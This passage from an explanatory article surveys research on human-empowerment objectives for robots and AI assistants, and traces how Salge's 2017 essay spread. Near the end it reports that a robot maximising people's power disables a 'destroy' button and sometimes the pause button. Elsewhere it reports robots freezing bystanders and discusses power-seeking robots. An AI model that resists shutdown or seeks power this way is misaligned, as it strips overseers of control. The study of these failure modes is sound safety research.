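| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
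| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could move the box, but the user's target never appears in that corner, so freeing the bystander never benefits the user and the assistant leaves the box in place. This resembles Salge's locked-door example, except that the trapped person is a bystander instead of the user. In another layout, the assistant pushes boxes towards the bystander's target, cannot pull them back, and stays on the target square for the rest of the episode.

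The comparison with goal inference favours empowerment. Inferring the user's goal did more damage in every row, though the differences in the first two were not statistically significant. The gap was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference to eliminate. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant had less reason to freeze them.

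The study measured how much influence people's actual behaviour had, whereas Salge's formula uses the maximum influence they could have. The percentages would therefore not carry over exactly to a robot of his design. But with either measure, a robot that computes only one person's empowerment has no reason to preserve anyone else's.

The obvious remedy is to count both people, which Yang and colleagues tried by adding the two empowerments together in 110 layouts. In the 106 where the original assistant disempowered the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. However, it also led the user to reach significantly fewer targets. Equal weighting also needs a justification. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead gives the most weight to whoever has the least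 power.

### Light switches instead of a door

A robot that maximises human empowerment may leave the door locked even with one person and no bystanders. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved in November 2026 that such a robot can prefer to give people broad influence over things unrelated to their goals.

In the smallest case that their proof covers, a person stands in a hall with doors to two rooms and wants to enter one of the rooms, but the robot doesn't know which. The hall also has three light switches on the wall, which are irrelevant to the person's goal. The robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both, and the person has time for one action.

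If the doors work, the person can enter the first room, enter the second or wait. That makes three outcomes, or log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the switches work, the person can flip any one of the three or wait, which makes four outcomes, or 2 bits. The robot therefore turns on the switches, and the person can't enter either room.

The gap between switches and doors widens with more switches and more time. With four rooms, seven switches and three steps, the switches give 9 bits and the doors about 3.70. A person can keep flipping switches at every step, whereas entering a room ends the episode. In these longer cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole sequences of events, while Salge and Polani count only what the person perceives at the end. The two counts are the same for a single action, so the small example applies directly to the 2017 proposal.

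A designer could avoid the problem by having the robot's model of the person register only the person's position. Working switches then give 0 bits, and the robot opens the doors. But the designer has decided that lighting doesn't matter, which will be wrong for someone who wants to read.

Few real robots will face such a stark choice. To see how the measures compare in less contrived settings, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so any influence a person had could matter to them. They ranked the situations by empowerment and by how well a person could attain their goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Even without useless switches, then, empowerment is only a rough guide to whether people can get what they want.

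The measure of goal attainment comes from Heitzig and Potham, who object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of people's ability to attain goals. Their alternative starts from a list of goals that a person might have:

I = log2 Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, with a discount for goals that take longer. The sum runs over all the goals on the list. The exponent ζ, for which Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, makes reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. In the hall, working doors make both goals certain, so the score is log2 2 = 1 bit. Working switches make both goals impossible and the score minus infinity, so the robot opens the doors.

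This measure also detects inverted controls, which have the same empowerment as normal ones. Someone whose every attempt leads to the wrong room attains nothing, at least until they work out the inversion.

This measure does not rule out the *I, Robot* scenario. Let ζ = 2. If we treat the 16 outcomes behind 4 bits as goals, and an 80% risk of death leaves each attainable with probability 0.2, freedom scores log2(16 × 0.2²) ≈ −0.64, while a cell with two certain goals scores 1. The robot would prefer confinement once the risk passed about 65%, compared with 75% for empowerment.

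Someone also has to supply the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving it from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, so that the robot does not need to know what any particular person wants. A goal missing from the list does not affect the score, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximises the score can exploit the choice of list. The robot must also predict how people would pursue goals they may not have, and any error in that prediction affects the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure is a safe objective on its own.

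## How did the essay spread, and who took up the idea?

At least five other websites reprinted Salge's essay in July 2017. Scientific American's *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans* and a copy on the science news site Tech Xplore are the earliest dated reprints, both from 11 July, so The Conversation must have published the original by then. The Greek news site Proto Thema and the robotics site Robohub followed, and then The Next Web ran it as *Asimov's Laws won't actually stop robots from harming us* (2017).

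The idea also spread through news coverage of the technical paper, much of which drew on two press releases. The University of Hertfordshire issued *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans* (2017) the day after the paper came out. Frontiers, the journal's publisher, issued *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* in July. The technology site New Atlas rewrote the Hertfordshire release, and the World Economic Forum ran the Frontiers text as *Why empowering robots is the key to working with them* (Hastings, 2017). The fullest independent coverage was an interview with Salge in Quanta Magazine, which Wired reran five days later as *How to Build a Robot That Won't Take Over the World* (Pavlus, 2017).

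| Type | Date in 2017 | Outlet | What it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original essay | By 11 July | The Conversation | Salge's text |
| Republication | 11 July | Scientific American | Essay with a new subheading |
| Republication | 11 July | Tech Xplore | Essay |
| Republication | 13 July | Proto Thema | Essay with a different subheading |
| Republication | 17 July | Robohub | Essay |
| Republication | 21 July | The Next Web | Essay with a reworded headline |
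| Press release | 30 June | University of Hertfordshire | Announcement of the paper |
| Press release | 18 July | Frontiers | Second announcement of the paper |
| Rewritten press release | 30 June or later | New Atlas | Report using the Hertfordshire text |
| Reprinted press release | December | World Economic Forum | Frontiers text |
| Independent reporting | 1 November | Quanta Magazine | Interview with Salge |
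| Reprinted interview | 6 November | Wired | Same interview with a new headline |

### What editors changed in the copies

The copies keep the body of the essay, including the last paragraph, where Salge admits how much work remains, but change the headlines and subheadings. Salge wrote that robots should be empowered "to maximise the possible ways they can act" so that they can pick the best solution. Scientific American turned this sentence into a subheading about robots empowered to pick the best solution, which keeps the result Salge hopes for but omits the quoted words, the actual proposal. Robohub linked to Scientific American's copy the same day, with the shortened sentence as its only summary.

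Proto Thema took its subheading from the same sentence in The Conversation's text, but kept the part about maximising possible actions and dropped the part about the best solution. The Next Web changed "we've developed a better solution" to "here's a better solution", so readers can no longer tell from its headline that the people praising the solution also developed it.

### What the essay shares with the first press release

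Much of the essay's wording is also in the Hertfordshire release. Both describe empowerment as the "opposite of helplessness" and refer to translating "this social concept" into "quantifiable and operational" language. Both call the simulated behaviour surprisingly "natural" and use the phrase "servants, companions and co-workers" for the roles robots might take. The release also includes the essay's closing remark about keeping robots "ethical" only "in the most naive sense", but as a quotation from Polani. The overlap doesn't show who wrote the phrases first, since the researchers may have supplied them to the press office.

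The release is closer to the paper than the essay is in two respects. According to the release, empowerment could lead a robot to protect itself, protect a human partner, and "stick around and follow the human's lead". The last reflects transfer empowerment, which Salge leaves out of the essay. The release also describes an agent that seeks the most options "it can reliably attain", while the essay's phrase about maximising possible actions leaves out reliability.

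On the other hand, the essay is franker about the limits of the method, since the release contains nothing like Salge's closing admission.

### What the reporting kept and dropped

New Atlas names the university as its source, and its quotation from Salge repeats a typo in the release, "a recent a call for ethical standards". The article explains how empowerment covers the First and Third Laws but gives no counterpart to the Second, although the release had offered one. It also does not mention how much computation it takes to calculate empowerment.

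According to the Frontiers release, *Empowering robots for ethical behavior*, the team "mathematically coded" the concept of empowerment so that a robot could adopt it, which makes the method sound ready for use. Salge is more cautious at the end of the release, saying that empowerment "might form an important part" of a robot's ethical behaviour. The World Economic Forum kept that quotation but put it under a title calling empowering robots "the key to working with them".

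Quanta Magazine raised a worry that the essay doesn't address, which is that designing a machine to affect the world might sound like a way to create the powerful, self-interested systems that the philosopher Nick Bostrom fears. Salge's answer was to have the robot look after a person's empowerment as well as its own. But the robot would still seek influence, and the outcome would depend on how the designer weights its empowerment against the person's. Salge was "a bit on the fence" about the threat from AI. He thought lost jobs, lost privacy and a possible loss of democracy were more pressing in the short term.

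The interviewer also asked why the researchers had tested the idea only in virtual environments. Salge replied that computing a robot's and a human's channel capacity far into the future was too hard in a setting as rich as the real world, which was "why we're not putting this on any real robot yet". The physical robot that followed a co-worker around a room does not contradict this, because it computed only its own empowerment.

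In one place, the interview makes the paper's evidence sound stronger than it is. Salge describes a robot that "would actually block the laser" when a person comes close, whereas the paper's simulation only scores the positions a robot might take. Wired's new headline refers to a robot that "won't take over the world", but Salge gives no such assurance in the interview.

None of this coverage explains that Salge and Polani meant empowerment to work alongside a robot's main task. It also doesn't show how much influence the essay itself had. New Atlas, Quanta Magazine and both press releases refer to the paper without mentioning the essay, and none of the republications gives a readership figure.

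### Robots that move through crowds

Researchers who build on Salge and Polani's proposal also cite the paper. An early example, *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is about robots that must move among people without disturbing them. In the 2017 proposal, a robot computes human empowerment each time it chooses an action. The 2020 method instead uses human empowerment as a reward while the robot learns by trial and error in simulation, so the trained robot can act without repeating the calculation at every step.

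Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of a Lost Metric*, used human empowerment to evaluate robots rather than control them. They wanted to know how much a robot restricts the people around it, whatever method it uses to navigate. In their simulation, a robot and several pedestrians start on a circle and each head for the opposite side, so they all meet near the middle. A grid represents each pedestrian's surroundings, recording where others are and how fast they are moving.

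Three neural networks estimate each pedestrian's empowerment one step ahead. The first assigns a probability to each action the pedestrian might take, the second predicts the grid that would result, and the third uses that grid to estimate which action was taken. If the first network gives an action a probability of one quarter and the third identifies it with certainty, the score is log2 4, or 2 bits. The score is zero if the grid provides no information about the action.

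Empowerment fell as the pedestrians converged, recovered after they had passed, and was lower in larger crowds. This agrees with common sense. Empowerment also gives more detail than a standard discomfort measure, which stayed at zero until someone came very close. Baddam and colleagues also ran 500 trials with each of four navigation methods. A robot that drove straight ahead and one trained with the learning algorithm SAC each differed significantly from all the others.

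However, a method with a higher empowerment score is not necessarily safer. The straight-driving robot succeeded in only 5% of its trials, compared with 99% for SAC. A collision ended the trial, and the researchers kept failed trials in the average. They acknowledge that a method with a low success rate can therefore still have a high empowerment score. The calculation excludes whatever a pedestrian loses by being hit, so the measure misses the injuries that Salge most wanted robots to prevent. The pedestrians were also simulated, and the researchers call for studies with real people.

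### An assistant that stops at the next decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the user has to find and fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the user has a real choice to make.

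The training data are programs written by people. The method cuts a program at a random point and uses an existing language model to estimate how likely each next piece of text is. It multiplies these probabilities and keeps the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four pieces have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 40%. The product of the first three is about 77%, but including the fourth lowers it to about 31%. The assistant therefore learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the user.

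Predictable typing carries little information about the finished program, so if the assistant does it, the user's next action makes more difference, which is the link with empowerment. Ellis and colleagues aim to raise effective empowerment, whereas Salge and Polani used potential empowerment.

In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred the Empower assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test, another language model played the programmer. Compared with ordinary training on human-written code, training assistants with Empower nearly tripled that model's success rate on difficult problems, an average increase of 192%.

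This is the most practical result so far and includes real users, but it concerns usefulness rather than safety. Predictable code can still be harmful. If many programmers make the same security mistake, a language model will assign that mistake a high probability, and the assistant will learn to write it without pausing. Empower also drops robot empowerment and the prediction of physical consequences, so it keeps little of the proposed replacement for Asimov's laws. Its connection to the 2017 paper may also be loose, because Ellis and colleagues take the idea of empowering a human user from later algorithms by Du and colleagues and by Myers and colleagues.

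### Labels on the buttons

Heitzig and Potham (2025) respond directly to Salge and Polani in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They replace channel capacity with an early version of their own goal-based measure, which accounts for what the person knows and how well they choose. They also give ways to compute it exactly, by working backwards from the final outcomes, or approximately, through trial-and-error learning.

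Heitzig and Potham's measure of a person's power depends on whether the person knows what their actions will do. If a robot has two unlabeled buttons, one for tea and one for coffee, a person who wants tea will press the right one half the time. With Heitzig and Potham's suggested exponent of 2, the person's power is log2(2 × 0.5²), or −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons, the person can always get the drink they want, and their power rises to log2 2, or 1 bit. Each button always produces the same drink, so human empowerment in Salge and Polani's sense is 1 bit in both cases, and their robot has no reason to add the labels.

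To encourage such behaviour, Heitzig and Potham have the robot assume that people expect the worst reaction it has not ruled out. They chose this assumption, which they do not claim is realistic, because it gives the robot a reason to make promises, such as to respond to a certain command in a certain way. This approach is a better counterpart to Asimov's Second Law than transfer empowerment, which rewards consistent disobedience as much as consistent obedience.

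### Sharing power among many people

The 2025 measure already combines the power of several people. In their August 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive a formula for doing so from explicit requirements. For instance, it must not matter who a person is, and moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise the total:

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

I is one person's power in bits, and the sum runs over everyone. The number ξ determines how strongly the formula favours people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1, and one person has 4 bits while another has 1 bit. An extra bit for the first person raises P by about 0.08, but an extra bit for the second raises it by about 0.85, so a robot that maximised P would help the second person.

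This protection has limits. At ξ = 1, large enough gains to two other people with 1 bit each can make up for taking someone's last bit, though no gain to only one such person can. At ξ = 3, large enough gains to eight such people are needed. The designer who sets ξ therefore decides how many people must benefit before the robot may leave someone with no choice.

The new measure also changes how a robot would behave towards a single person. Salge and Polani's robot would offer as many distinct options as possible, while Heitzig and Potham's would offer fewer if the person found it hard to choose. In their model, a person who chooses only moderately well should get about six options. The robot would also ask people to confirm some orders. It would ask for one confirmation if people make mistakes 10% of the time and delay does little harm.

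Heitzig and Potham also replace the greedy rule, because they expect the measure to miss some important aspects of power. Their robot chooses at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. At one setting, an action that scores 1 bit higher is twice as likely. The randomness stops the robot from pursuing a flawed score to the extreme, but it also makes the robot sometimes take an action it has rated as worse.

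Heitzig and Potham's analysis of off switches is less reassuring. A person has one button to pause the robot and another to destroy it, and the robot can disable either. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently remove the help it gives. It also disables the pause button if it expects people to use the buttons too often, or if they depend too heavily on its help. Heitzig and Potham prove these results for small invented situations and leave tests with real people to later work.

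Heitzig and Potham also return to the worry about power-seeking machines. A robot that did research and shared its findings might give people more power while gaining even more for itself, because only the robot could understand some of the findings. They consider it debatable whether this would be a problem if human power also grew. Their formula contains no term for the robot's own power, so it would limit the robot's gains only if the robot predicted that those gains would reduce people's power.
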